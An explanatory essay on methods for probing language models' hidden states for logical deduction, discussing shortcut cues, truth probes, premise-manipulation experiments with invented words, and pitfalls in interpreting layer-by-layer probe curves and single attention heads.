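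The type of reasoning and the benchmark were the same label under two names, so the probe could equally well have learned to recognise the benchmark. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary and layout, and αNLI offers two possible answers where the others offer four. The number of answers wasn't the only clue, because the probe remained nearly perfect when the researchers compared only LogiQA and ARC. (They also report that a classifier given only the number of answers scored 33.3%. This is puzzling, since it could identify every αNLI problem and guess between the other two, which should give about 67%.)

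Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the source benchmark, the number of answers and the response length from the hidden states. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that format explained the whole separation.

That conclusion is too strong. Removing the source by regression essentially subtracts each benchmark's average hidden state, which leaves all three types of problem with the same average. With equal averages and equal numbers of examples, the best weights for a logistic probe are zero, so it can only guess. Accuracy would have collapsed even if the model had used three completely different methods of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they leave to future work a version that keeps the source. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy can't count as evidence of separate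 reasoning modes.

To fix this, the dataset should use the same animal names, sentence patterns and lengths with every group. If Gordon is always a German Shepherd, a probe can predict "carnivore" from the name alone, so names should rotate among breeds.

Logic problems can contain subtler clues. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to decide whether a statement followed from a list of facts and rules. It was almost perfect on new problems from the same generator but did much worse on the same kind of problem from a different generator. One clue is the number of rules. Adding rules can only make more statements provable, so "provable" is the better guess when there are many rules. A probe trained on hidden states from such problems could pick up the same clue.

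Testing on another dataset helps expose this. Pirozelli, Cozman and colleagues (2023) trained encoder models, including RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, to judge logical validity on several datasets. When they probed models trained on one dataset with problems from another, they found little transfer across four logic datasets. The models had apparently learned features of particular datasets rather than a general skill. These models are old, so the result is only weak evidence about current ones, but the test is still useful. A modest version for the animal probe would be to train it on "Gordon is a German Shepherd" and test it on "My neighbour's German Shepherd is called Gordon".

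### A worked check with held-out pairs

The most direct way to find out whether the probe has learned the table of breeds is to train it on the groups of some breeds and test it on the others. This test could run on the existing animal data with a few changes.

1. Use only sentences that name the breed and don't mention the group, such as "Gordon is a German Shepherd".
2. Choose about 150 of the 753 breeds, spread across the eight groups, and remove their group labels from the training data. Remove statements such as "German Shepherd is a Carnivore" as well.
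3. Keep the breed labels for all 753, so that the probe still learns to recognise a German Shepherd. Without these labels, isOfClass would have no trained output for the held-out breeds.
4. Train the probe at each layer, and measure the accuracy of isOfMacroclass separately for seen and held-out breeds, on new sentences in both cases.
5. Repeat the procedure with input embeddings, an untrained model and the control task.

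On the control task, accuracy for held-out breeds should be close to chance for a probe of any size, because nothing connects a breed to its random group. If accuracy is clearly higher, labels have leaked.

Holding out whole families makes the test much harder. For example, the probe could train on cats, bears and weasels as carnivores and never receive a group label for any dog. A probe trained on Belgian Shepherds as carnivores will probably label German Shepherds as carnivores too, because the two breeds have similar hidden states. The group label would then still come from the probe, with the model supplying only the similarity. The accuracies below are invented to show how the results might look.

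| What the hidden states contain | Seen breeds | Held-out breeds | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the identity of each breed | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Which breeds resemble each other | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| The group, in a form shared by all its members | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Only the last row would be good evidence that the model, and not the probe, connects German Shepherds with carnivores. Even then, the model might have recalled the connection without deriving anything about Gordon. A researcher can test whether it did only by changing the premises. A low score for held-out families is harder to interpret, because the model may encode "carnivore" differently for dogs than for cats, in which case the probe has learned the wrong pattern for dogs.

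The number of breeds limits the precision of the test, however many sentences there are, because sentences about the same breed tend to succeed or fail together. With 150 held-out breeds and an accuracy of 0.90, the standard error is about $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/150}\approx0.024$, so a gap of two or three points between seen and held-out breeds could be due to chance. Holding out a different fifth of the breeds in each of five runs would test all 753 breeds. If the groups differ greatly in size, averaging the per-group accuracies would also prevent a probe from scoring well by always predicting the largest group.

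The same design works for FrameNet. To test Attack → Emotions, one would remove the Emotions label from sentences that contain Attack and train the probe to detect Emotions using sentences with the other explicit frames. The label must be missing from the Attack sentences, not negative, because negative labels would train the probe to predict that attacks involve no emotions. Hostile_encounter is similar enough to Attack that both should be held out together. To pass the test, the probe would have to give Emotions a higher truth degree in the held-out sentences than in sentences with none of the six explicit frames, since a probe that gives Emotions a high truth degree in every sentence would also do so in the held-out ones.

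## Whether the conclusion is derived from the premises or recalled

Even if the hidden states mark carnivores in the same way for every family of animals, the model may have recalled from its training that German Shepherds are carnivores and deduced nothing about Gordon. Adding the rule to the input doesn't distinguish the two, because a model given "German Shepherds are carnivores. Gordon is a German Shepherd" would reach "carnivore" whether it applied the rule or ignored it and relied on memory.

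Deduction and recall give different results only when the premises support a conclusion that memory does not support. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a dataset of reasoning problems that can include such cases. A program creates a chain of three to ten categories, each a kind of the next, places a named individual in the chain and works upwards from there with modus ponens. It then translates the premises into simple English. The categories can be real and correctly arranged, real but wrongly arranged, or invented. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) gives an example with wrongly arranged categories, in which vertebrates are carnivores, carnivores are spicy and Rex is a vertebrate, so Rex is spicy. In its example with invented categories, Max is a lempus, lempuses are tumpuses and tumpuses are bright, so Max is bright.

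A version of Gordon's case with a false premise would be "Every German Shepherd is a herbivore. Gordon is a German Shepherd." A model that deduces the answer from these premises would reach "herbivore", while one that recalls it from training would reach "carnivore". But if the probe doesn't find "herbivore", the model may have given little weight to a premise that contradicts its training. Invented words such as "lempus" avoid this problem because the model has learned no facts about them that could contradict the premises.

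Saparov and He had GPT-3 and InstructGPT write out their reasoning. Most individual steps were valid, even with invented categories. The models had more trouble choosing between several valid steps. They had much less trouble with this when the categories matched the real world, so stored knowledge seems to have helped even though the text contained all the rules. Both models are old (2020 and 2022), and written reasoning doesn't show whether the hidden states contain a conclusion that the model hasn't written down.

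### Probes for truth

The Logic Tensor Probe has a fixed list of labels for each predicate, which makes it awkward to use with categories that change from problem to problem. Other researchers train a single probe to tell whether a sentence is true, whatever it is about. The probe is a direction $\theta$ in the space of hidden states:

$$p(x)=\sigma(x\cdot\theta),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With labelled sentences, researchers can find $\theta$ by logistic regression. They can also subtract the average hidden state of the false sentences from that of the true ones, a method called mass-mean probing.

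Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no truth labels. It trains on pairs made of a sentence and its negation, with hidden states $x^+$ and $x^-$, and minimises the average of

$$\left[1-p(x^+)-p(x^-)\right]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalises a probe when the two probabilities don't sum to one. The Logic Tensor Network's negation follows the same rule, giving ¬A the truth degree $1-a$ when A has the truth degree $a$. A probe could satisfy the first term by returning 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises it unless one of the two probabilities is near zero. A pair at 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a pair at 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss, so somebody still has to check which end of the direction means "true".

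Other properties besides truth also fit this pattern. In most pairs, for example, a textbook would contain one sentence but not the other. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) objected that truth probes might identify properties that merely correlate with truth. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) found that this risk is greatest when truth isn't the most salient feature of the data. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) proposes a partial check. It reformulates the search as an eigenvalue problem, in which the eigenvalues roughly indicate how well a dataset isolates a single feature.

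CCS has a further limitation in the Gordon example because it relates a sentence only to its own negation. A probe that labels "Gordon is a carnivore" true and "Gordon is not a carnivore" false fully satisfies CCS, even if the model recalled the answer. One could add a term for modus ponens to the loss, but then the probe might learn the rule itself. It is safer to leave the rule out of training and test whether the probe's outputs are consistent with it.

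### Premises affirmed, denied and scrambled

Schouten and Bloem, who had also worked on the Logic Tensor Probe, ran such a test with colleagues in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2025). They trained truth probes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and on OLMo-7b, with and without instruction tuning, then measured how the probability of a hypothesis changed depending on the premise before it.

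In one of their examples, the premise is "December is during the winter for New York" and the hypothesis is "In New York, days are shortest in December". The input labels each sentence correct or incorrect, and the probe reads the hidden state of the full stop after the hypothesis's label. The hypothesis therefore appears in the text, unlike the conclusion about Gordon. Because it appears with both labels, its presence alone doesn't reveal whether it is true. The experiment tests whether a model uses the premises to judge a stated conclusion, which is a weaker ability than drawing the conclusion unprompted.

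The data came from EntailmentBank and SNLI. EntailmentBank consists of school science questions with supporting facts, many of which may have been in a model's training data. SNLI consists of sentences about pictures, such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". The models had no access to the pictures, so they had no stored information about what was in them. In both datasets, some hypotheses follow from their premises and others contradict them.

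Each hypothesis appeared in five conditions: with no premise, with the premise affirmed, with the premise denied, with an unrelated premise, and with a corrupted premise in which random letters replaced the words. The premise effect is the change that the affirmed premise makes:

$$PE=p(h;q^+)-p(h).$$

Its average size is the probe's premise sensitivity. Schouten and colleagues express all errors as multiples of the premise effect, so that a probe with weak reactions doesn't look more consistent than one with strong reactions. For a corrupted premise $\tilde q$ and an unrelated premise $q'$, neither of which should matter,

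$$E1=\frac{|p(h;\tilde q)-p(h)|}{|PE|},\qquad E2=\frac{|p(h;q')-p(h)|}{|PE|}.$$

The other two scores concern denial. They are easiest to follow with $r$ for the share of the premise effect that remains when the text calls the premise incorrect:

$$r=\frac{p(h;q^-)-p(h)}{PE},\qquad E3=\max(r,0),\qquad E4=|r-1|.$$

E3 is zero if denying a supporting premise removes all the support it provides, as it should when the model relies on the text. E4 is zero if the denial makes no difference, which would be reasonable for a model that relies on its own knowledge of the premise over the text's denial. The two scores always sum to at least 1, so they can't both be low.

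Suppose a probe gives the hypothesis about short days the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Probability of the hypothesis | Error score |
|---|---|---|
| No premise | 0.50 | |
| Premise affirmed | 0.80 | (PE = 0.30) |
| Premise corrupted | 0.56 | E1 = 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2 |
| Premise unrelated | 0.38 | E2 = 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.4 |
| Premise denied | 0.59 | E3 = 0.3, E4 = 0.7 |

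Here $r$ is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3, so 30% of the support remains after the denial. If denying the premise had lowered the probability to 0.41, $r$ would be −0.3, E3 would be 0 and E4 would be 1.3.

### What moved the truth probes

The premises had a large effect, mostly in the right direction. The next table shows average probabilities for logistic-regression probes on the smaller Llama 2 and for the model's own output. The output probabilities are calculated from the probabilities of the words "correct" and "incorrect". Schouten and colleagues trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses with affirmed premises. Accuracy is for inputs with affirmed premises.

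| | Accuracy | Entailed, premise affirmed | Entailed, premise denied | No premise | Contradicted, premise denied | Contradicted, premise affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, model's output | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| EntailmentBank, trained without premises (layer 14) | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| EntailmentBank, trained with premises (layer 14) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
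| SNLI, model's output | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| SNLI, trained without premises (layer 13) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| SNLI, trained with premises (layer 26) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Recall can't explain the SNLI rows, because the model has no memory of the pictures. The probe in the fifth row was trained without premises, so it couldn't have learned to combine them with hypotheses. It could have learned a different shortcut, since Poliak and colleagues showed in 2018 that the wording of SNLI hypotheses often reveals their labels. But if the probe relied only on such clues, adding a premise should not have changed its output coherently.

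The results for denied premises are less encouraging. On SNLI, the probe trained with premises gave entailed hypotheses an average of 0.50 with no premise, 0.88 with the premise affirmed and 0.68 with the premise denied, so nearly half of the rise remained after the denial. A model might reasonably discount the word "incorrect" on EntailmentBank if it has learned that the premise is true, but it has no such grounds on SNLI, where the premises describe particular pictures. The denied premise may have raised the hypothesis's score through its vocabulary, since water is associated with wetness whether or not the description is correct. A more charitable explanation is that a rejected description is often nearly right. If "Four children are playing in some water" is incorrect, there may be three children. The probe trained without premises did even worse, rating entailed hypotheses higher after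 a denied premise than after an affirmed one.

The error scores for the same probes show how much irrelevant text mattered.

| | E1 (corrupted) | E2 (unrelated) | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, model's output | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.11 |
| EntailmentBank, trained without premises | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 1.15 |
| EntailmentBank, trained with premises | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
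| SNLI, model's output | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 1.35 |
| SNLI, trained without premises | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| SNLI, trained with premises | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

An E1 of 0.89 means that a string of random letters typically changed the probe's output for the hypothesis almost as much as the real premise did. E1 ignores the direction of the change, so it doesn't show that the letters supported the hypothesis. Irrelevant text could raise the output for some hypotheses and lower it for others, leaving the average unchanged. Even so, a change after a single added sentence is poor evidence that the model used the sentence's content. Schouten and colleagues conclude that the models were only partly coherent and that current truth probes don't justify attributing beliefs to them. They add that the fault could lie in the probes or in the models, though similar errors across several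 probing methods make a single faulty method a less likely cause.

The larger Llama 2 did not have consistently lower error scores than the smaller one. After instruction tuning, errors in OLMo's later layers leaned more towards E4, so it mattered more whether the text called a premise correct or incorrect. This may be because the tuning taught the model to take earlier assertions as true.

On EntailmentBank, Schouten and colleagues found no layer of the smaller Llama 2 where probes were accurate but insensitive to premises. There was therefore no sign of a stage at which the model had recalled the answer before the premises had influenced it. The layers with the fewest errors were not always useful. For mass-mean probes trained on SNLI without premises, errors were lowest at layer 32, where accuracy was 0.45, no better than guessing.

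### Moving a premise along the truth direction

So far, Schouten and colleagues had changed only the text, and every change of text also changes words and length. In a second experiment, using the larger Llama 2 and EntailmentBank, they kept the text fixed and changed the premise's hidden states. At layers 8 to 14, they shifted the hidden states of the premise's verdict ("correct") and the full stop after it towards "false" along the truth direction. They then used the same direction to read the probability of the hypothesis.

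Entailed hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable. The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points for entailed hypotheses. Schouten and colleagues infer that the truth direction is a causal mediator, meaning that a premise's position along it partly determines a later hypothesis's position.

The opposite signs matter because truth could spread from one sentence to the next in a simpler way. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studied a one-layer transformer trained on text in which true statements appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Keeping track of whether such text has been reliable so far makes it easier to predict, and the small model developed a truth direction. A model that did only this would treat every sentence after a false premise as more likely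 to be false, so contradicted hypotheses would have become less probable too. Instead, they became more probable. The model must have taken some account of how the premise and the hypothesis relate, though associations between their words could supply part of that relation.

Logistic regression had the highest accuracy in most comparisons on the smaller model, but moving a premise along its direction changed the hypotheses less than moving it the same distance along the mass-mean direction. The experiment examined only the hidden state of the hypothesis. Activation patching and similar methods could test whether such a change also affects the words the model produces.

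### Context in newer models

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) examined four newer models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. For each statement, they prompted the model to support it and to refute it, then subtracted the hidden state for the false response from the one for the true response. They compared this difference, which they call a truth vector, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The two vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers, closest in direction in middle layers, and in some cases further apart again in later layers. Passages that conflicted with the model's stored knowledge changed the vector's direction more than passages that agreed with that knowledge.

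The last result would be expected if the models weigh the text against memory, but the measurement can't show that truth is what changed. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both of its vectors, leaving the two main measurements, the angle between the vectors and the ratio of their lengths, unchanged. Both measurements would therefore be the same with random truth labels, so they describe the difference between supporting and refuting a statement at least as well as the difference between true and false. Adarsh and colleagues also found no consistent link between these measurements and the probabilities of "True" and "False" in the output.

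### A design in invented words

A test of deduction can combine PrOntoQA's invented categories with Schouten and colleagues' changes to the premises. The basic input is "Every wug is a dax. Gordon is a wug. Here is Gordon." The text never says that Gordon is a dax and asks no question. The probe reads the hidden state at the last "Gordon", where even a left-to-right model has already processed both premises. Every condition ends with the same sentence, so the probe always reads the same word.

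The comparison of probe and model showed that the probe must not learn the rule, so it should train only on stated memberships. For example, "Gordon is a dax. Max is a wug. Here is Gordon." is labeled "dax", and "Gordon is a wug. Max is a dax. Here is Gordon." is labeled "wug". Both texts contain the same words, so the probe has to learn which category belongs to Gordon and can't succeed just by spotting "dax". Each category needs its own output between 0 and 1 because Gordon can be both a wug and a dax.

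The test then varies the premises. It is better to replace the rule with a premise that keeps its words but removes the logical connection than to delete it. Deleting the rule would also remove the word "dax", so the output of a probe that reacts only to words would change just as that of a probe that detects deduction would.

| Condition | Premises | Deduction predicts for "dax" | Recall predicts | Word co-occurrence predicts |
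|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full premises | Every wug is a dax. Gordon is a wug. | High | Baseline | High |
| Rule removed | Every wug saw a dax. Gordon is a wug. | Baseline | Baseline | High |
| Fact removed | Every wug is a dax. Gordon saw a wug. | Baseline | Baseline | High |
| Rule reversed | Every dax is a wug. Gordon is a wug. | Baseline | Baseline | High |
| Premises reordered | Gordon is a wug. Every wug is a dax. | High | Baseline | High |
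| Distractor rule | Every wug is a dax. Every blick is a fep. Gordon is a wug. | High, with "fep" at baseline | Baseline for both | High for both |

"Baseline" is the probe's score for a category when nothing in the text bears on it. Reversing the rule is the most precise of these tests, because it keeps the same words as the full premises and only swaps the order of two of them. Reordering the premises doesn't separate deduction from co-occurrence, but it detects shortcuts that depend on position, such as choosing the last category mentioned before the closing sentence. If the premises used "German Shepherd" and "carnivore" instead of "wug" and "dax", the recall column would read "High" in every row, so real words can't show whether the model deduced the conclusion or recalled it.

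Real scores will not fall neatly into "high" and "baseline". One summary uses the fact that modus ponens needs both premises, while associations can add up one at a time. Let $s$ be the probe's score before the sigmoid, and include a condition in which both premises are replaced ("Every wug saw a dax. Gordon saw a wug."). The interaction is

$$s_{\text{full}}-s_{\text{no rule}}-s_{\text{no fact}}+s_{\text{neither}}.$$

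Suppose $s$ is −4 with neither premise and each premise adds 2 by association. The scores are then −4, −2, −2 and 0, and the interaction is 0 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. If the score stays at −4 until both premises are present and then rises to 0, the interaction is 4. With probabilities, the additive case would appear to have an interaction of 0.28, because the sigmoid turns its scores into 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50.

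In four of the six conditions, the premises leave at least one of the tested conclusions undetermined. If every dax is a wug and Gordon is a wug, Gordon may or may not be a dax. A probe trained only to separate members from non-members may place such cases anywhere between the two. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard et al., 2025) addresses a related problem. It trains probes to separate true from not-true statements and measures how much the boundary shifts when the definition of truth changes. For the wug sentences, the simplest safeguard is to add a condition with "No wug is a dax", which provides a definite negative to compare with the undetermined cases.

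### Words, labels and distractors

"Wug" and "dax" are convenient for explanation but poor choices for the experiment. Linguists have used "wug" since the 1950s, and the DAX is Germany's main stock index. PrOntoQA's words have been public since 2022, so newer models may have been trained on them too. An experimenter should generate new words and change which category implies which from one problem to the next, so that no pairing is consistently right.

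A program should also check the label of every wug problem by testing whether the premises prove that Gordon is a dax, prove that he isn't, or leave it open. This is easy for problems this small, and *FOL-TRACES* (Lee, Liaw and Yogatama, 2025) shows that such checking works at scale. Its 7.4 million examples are based on chains of logical formulas, and software verifies each step. Most of the chains can't replace the wug sentences, because they simplify a formula, for example from "it is not sunny or breezy" to "it is not sunny and it is not breezy", and so have no separate premise to remove.

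Distractors can make the problem too hard for the model. *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment* (Tulchinskii, Voznyuk et al., 2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, tested on an extended version of PrOntoQA, answered 86% of one-step modus ponens problems correctly without distractors but only 61% with five. If the probe's score for "dax" also fell after a distractor, the model might have failed to make a deduction it makes in simpler text. Running each problem a second time with a question at the end would show which ones the model can solve.

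A low score in the full-premises condition would also be ambiguous. The model might represent inferred categories differently from stated ones, and a probe trained on stated memberships would then miss them. A second probe, trained on inferred memberships and tested on held-out words, might find them. But that probe could learn to combine the two premises itself, so a positive result would be harder to interpret.

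### A heuristic that behaves like the rule

A model could pass all six conditions without using anything as general as modus ponens. It could look up the category that the text gives for Gordon, "wug", find the "is a" sentence with that word as its subject, and attach the last word of that sentence to Gordon. This produces "dax" from the full premises in either order. It produces nothing when the rule is reversed, because "wug" is then no longer the subject, and it ignores the distractor about blicks. Testing the model on other sentences would distinguish this lookup from modus ponens.

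| Premises | The lookup gives | Deduction gives |
|---|---|---|
| No wug is a dax. Gordon is a wug. | A dax | Not a dax |
| Every wug that sings is a dax. Gordon is a silent wug. | A dax | Undetermined |
| Every wug is a dax. Every dax is a fep. Gordon is a wug. | A dax | A dax and a fep |
| Every wug is a dax. Gordon is not a dax. | Nothing | Not a wug |

Failing the first row would be stronger evidence against derivation than failing only the last. A model that failed the first would not be distinguishing "every" from "no", so its success with "every" could hardly count as following a rule. Failing only the last would mean the model lacks modus tollens, which is no evidence against modus ponens.

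Shortcuts that nobody thought of are harder to test for. Saparov and He added distractor sentences to PrOntoQA because a model might otherwise guess the answers, and Zhang and colleagues found in their work on BERT that even the number of rules in a generated problem gave a clue to the answer. Testing on material from a different generator also helps here. Tulchinskii and colleagues looked for single attention heads that separate valid conclusions from invalid ones. For each head, they compared the query vector at the word "true" or "false" with the key vector at the end of the statement. They chose the best heads on the PrOntoQA problems and tried them on two other datasets. They describe one head in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as generalising across datasets. On the first of the two other datasets, its accuracy was between 55% and 74%, depending on the number of steps, and always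 above the model's own. On the second, where half the answers are "yes", it was between 51% and 54%, which is close to guessing.

No finite set of sentences can rule out every heuristic, but this objection weakens as the tests become more varied. A procedure that turns "every A is a B" and "x is an A" into "x is a B" for any A, B and x, but doesn't when "no" or "some" replaces "every", is modus ponens for universal rules, even if the network does it by looking up words. The dispute is then about which sentences the procedure works on. A model that passes with "every wug is a dax" but fails with "wugs are all daxes" has learned a sentence pattern, and its success with the first sentence is weak evidence about how it handles other wordings.

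## What a layer-by-layer curve can and cannot locate

Suppose a model passes the tests with invented words. The probe's accuracy for "dax" is at chance in the first layers and nearly perfect in the last, so the model seems to have deduced somewhere in between that Gordon is a dax. Manigrasso and colleagues look for the deduction at the layer where the truth degree is highest. Other candidates are the first layer where the probe beats the baseline and the layer where accuracy rises most. These three layers often differ, and the model may have made the deduction at any of them or at none.

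### Onset, steepest rise and peak

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a conclusion that some component writes there in layer 6 is still there in layer 7 unless a later component removes it. A curve can therefore stay high, or keep rising, long after the model has finished the step. What changes is how easily a probe can pick out the conclusion from everything else in the same vector. For a linear probe and two equally common groups with normally distributed values, the best possible accuracy is

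$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the groups' averages along the probe's direction, $\sigma$ is the spread within each group, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numbers below are invented.

| Layer | Distance $d$ | Spread $\sigma$ | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.79 |

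In this example, the model reaches the conclusion in layer 6. Probe accuracy first rises earlier, at layer 3, where a word association slightly improves the probe's accuracy. It peaks at layer 12 because the layers between 6 and 12 halve the spread within each group, without adding anything about daxes. By layer 20, new information has widened the spread again, so accuracy falls even though the distance between the groups hasn't changed.

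The onset also depends on the size of the test set. With 1,000 test sentences, accuracy has to reach about 53% to be two standard errors above chance. With 10,000 sentences, 51% is enough, so the onset can move to an earlier layer in the same model. If 24 layers contained nothing relevant and their scores varied independently, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one of them scored above the two-standard-error threshold.

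The steepest rise gives the right answer in the table, but it can mislead. *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) plots probe accuracy at each layer along with the change from one layer to the next. Pirozelli and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on logic problems, then probed the marker token at the start of the input. Accuracy stayed near the baseline through the lower and middle layers and rose steeply in the last few.

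The steep rise at the end of the curve may mark the layer where an attention head copies the answer to the marker token, rather than the layer where the model computes it. A classifier of this kind takes its answer from the marker token after the last layer, so fine-tuning only requires the answer to be there by then. The model could have determined validity much earlier, at the tokens of the problem itself.

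### Errors from the probes and the sampling

A curve from separately trained probes reflects both how the hidden states change with depth and how well training went at each layer. If the probe for layer 14 stopped training too early, the curve dips there for a reason unrelated to the language model. Training each probe several times from different starting weights shows how much its results vary by chance. Using one probe for all layers isn't a simple alternative, because a probe trained on one layer often fails on the next, where the same information may lie along a different direction.

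Picking the layer with the highest measured score biases that score upward. Suppose all 24 layers of BERT had a true accuracy of 0.80, and chance moved each measured score independently by about 0.02. The highest of the 24 scores would be about 0.84, and any layer could produce it. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on one set of sentences and reporting its score on another. They should also choose the best layer separately for each baseline, since otherwise only the real probe benefits from the selection.

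Skipping layers is another source of error. The best layers that Manigrasso and colleagues report are all multiples of four, so they probably measured only every fourth layer. Their released code should show whether they did.

Probing only every fourth layer can hide a short gap between steps or exaggerate it. If a premise becomes decodable at layer 9 and the conclusion at layer 10, both first show up at layer 12 and seem simultaneous. If the premise becomes decodable at layer 8 and the conclusion at layer 9, they show up at layers 8 and 12. A true gap of one layer therefore looks like no gap in three cases out of four, and like a gap of four layers in the other. Measuring every layer takes little compute, since one pass through the model yields all the hidden states and the probes are small.

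### A drop that depends on the probe

Falling curves need to be interpreted as carefully as rising ones. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, compares two kinds of probe on PrOntoQA problems with one to five steps. Both map hidden states to points in a five-dimensional space and learn to make the distances between points match differences in reasoning depth. One uses Euclidean space, and the other uses hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which leaves room for the branches of a tree.

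*What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason* gives rank correlations between predicted and true distances for individual layers of two language models with the same 28-layer architecture. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained in step-by-step reasoning, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had standard instruction tuning. On the DeepSeek model, the Euclidean probe's correlation stayed at about 0.97 from layer 8 to layer 21, fell to 0.842 at layer 23, recovered to 0.906 at layer 25 and dropped to 0.488 at layer 27. The hyperbolic probe still reached 0.967 at layer 27. On the Qwen model, both probes did well at layer 27 (0.955 and 0.967).

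The Euclidean curve for the DeepSeek model drops just before the model answers, but the hyperbolic probe still recovered information about depth at that point. The drop therefore shows that the Euclidean probes stopped working, not that the model discarded the information.

The hyperbolic probe may outperform the Euclidean one simply because it is easier to train. The author concludes that the advantage must come from the geometry of the hidden states because depth, being a single number, fits equally well into both spaces, but this doesn't rule out a difference in training. Between layers 25 and 27, the average length of DeepSeek's hidden-state vectors fell by 41%, while the variance in their length more than tripled. A few unusually long vectors could dominate the Euclidean probe's errors, whereas the map into hyperbolic space may compress them. Rescaling all hidden states to the same length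 before training would test this explanation.

Hyperbolic probes showed no advantage in *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026), where the task was to rank pairs by the model's uncertainty and Euclidean probes did at least as well. However, that comparison used layer 19 of a smaller Qwen model, and DeepSeek's Euclidean probe also did well until layer 21. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) recommends that studies of geometry report at least a coarse profile across depth along with any final-layer result.

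A layer-by-layer curve for reasoning depth doesn't locate a deduction, because depth is the number of steps a problem requires, not whether its conclusion follows from the premises. Problems with more steps also tend to have more sentences, so a probe could estimate depth partly from length.

### Tokens as well as layers

Changing which tokens the probe reads can alter a curve as much as changing the probe. In the same study, the hyperbolic probe reached 0.871 at layer 27 on words such as "Therefore" and "Wait" in the DeepSeek model's written reasoning, but only 0.468 on the last token and 0.390 on an average over all tokens. At layers 19, 23 and 25, it scored lower on the reasoning words than on the average over all tokens. A single curve can't show how scores vary across both tokens and layers, which takes a grid with a score for every token at every layer.

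In a left-to-right model, the cells before the end of the last premise can't contain the conclusion, so they serve as a built-in control. In "Every wug is a dax. Gordon is a wug. Here is Gordon.", these are the cells before the second "wug". If the probe predicts "dax" above baseline there, it must be using something other than the deduction.

The order of the sentences also affects whether a chain of steps spreads over layers or over tokens. Take a chain with two rules.

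| Text | Where "dax" can first appear | Where "fep" can first appear |
|---|---|---|
| Every wug is a dax. Every dax is a fep. Gordon is a wug. | Last "wug" | Last "wug" |
| Gordon is a wug. Every wug is a dax. Every dax is a fep. | First "dax" | "fep" |

In the first text, both rules appear before Gordon does. The model could combine them at "fep" into "every wug is a fep", then derive both of Gordon's categories in the same layer at the last "wug". In the second text, the model can derive "dax" at one token and "fep" at a later one. A probe at a closing "Here is Gordon" might then find both categories at the same layer, because attention heads had copied them from earlier positions. Neither curve would show the two steps in order, even though the model had taken two steps in the second text.

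### Attention, MLPs and single heads

Adding a probe between each layer's attention and its MLP doubles the resolution of the curve. Researchers can also probe each component's output separately. If "dax" is decodable from the MLP's output at some token but not from the MLP's input, the MLP is a good candidate for the component that performed the deduction. Decoding "dax" from the output without checking the input is much weaker evidence, because each component receives the whole residual stream. If "dax" is already in the stream and the MLP uses it for some other purpose, "dax" may also be decodable from the MLP's output.

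The finest-grained searches test single attention heads, as Tulchinskii and colleagues did to find heads that separate valid conclusions from invalid ones. Searching through so many heads makes the selection problem worse. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters has 784 heads. If their predictions on 600 problems were independent coin flips, the best head would still get about 56% right.

Tulchinskii and colleagues chose heads on 600 problems and tested them on a separate set of more than 1,000. In the DeepSeek model, the best head was right on 84% of problems with five steps of modus ponens, while the model's own answers were right on 63%. On one-step problems, the head was right on 98% and the model on 99%.

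Heads with high scores typically appeared after the first third of the layers. In Qwen models they were mostly in the final half or third, and in Llama models they were spread over the last two thirds. The same layers contained heads that consistently favored the wrong answer. One such head, in layer 22 of the DeepSeek model, was right on only 24% to 34% of problems in a second dataset. Reversing its answers would have made it one of the better heads, so averaging scores over a layer would hide information in individual heads.

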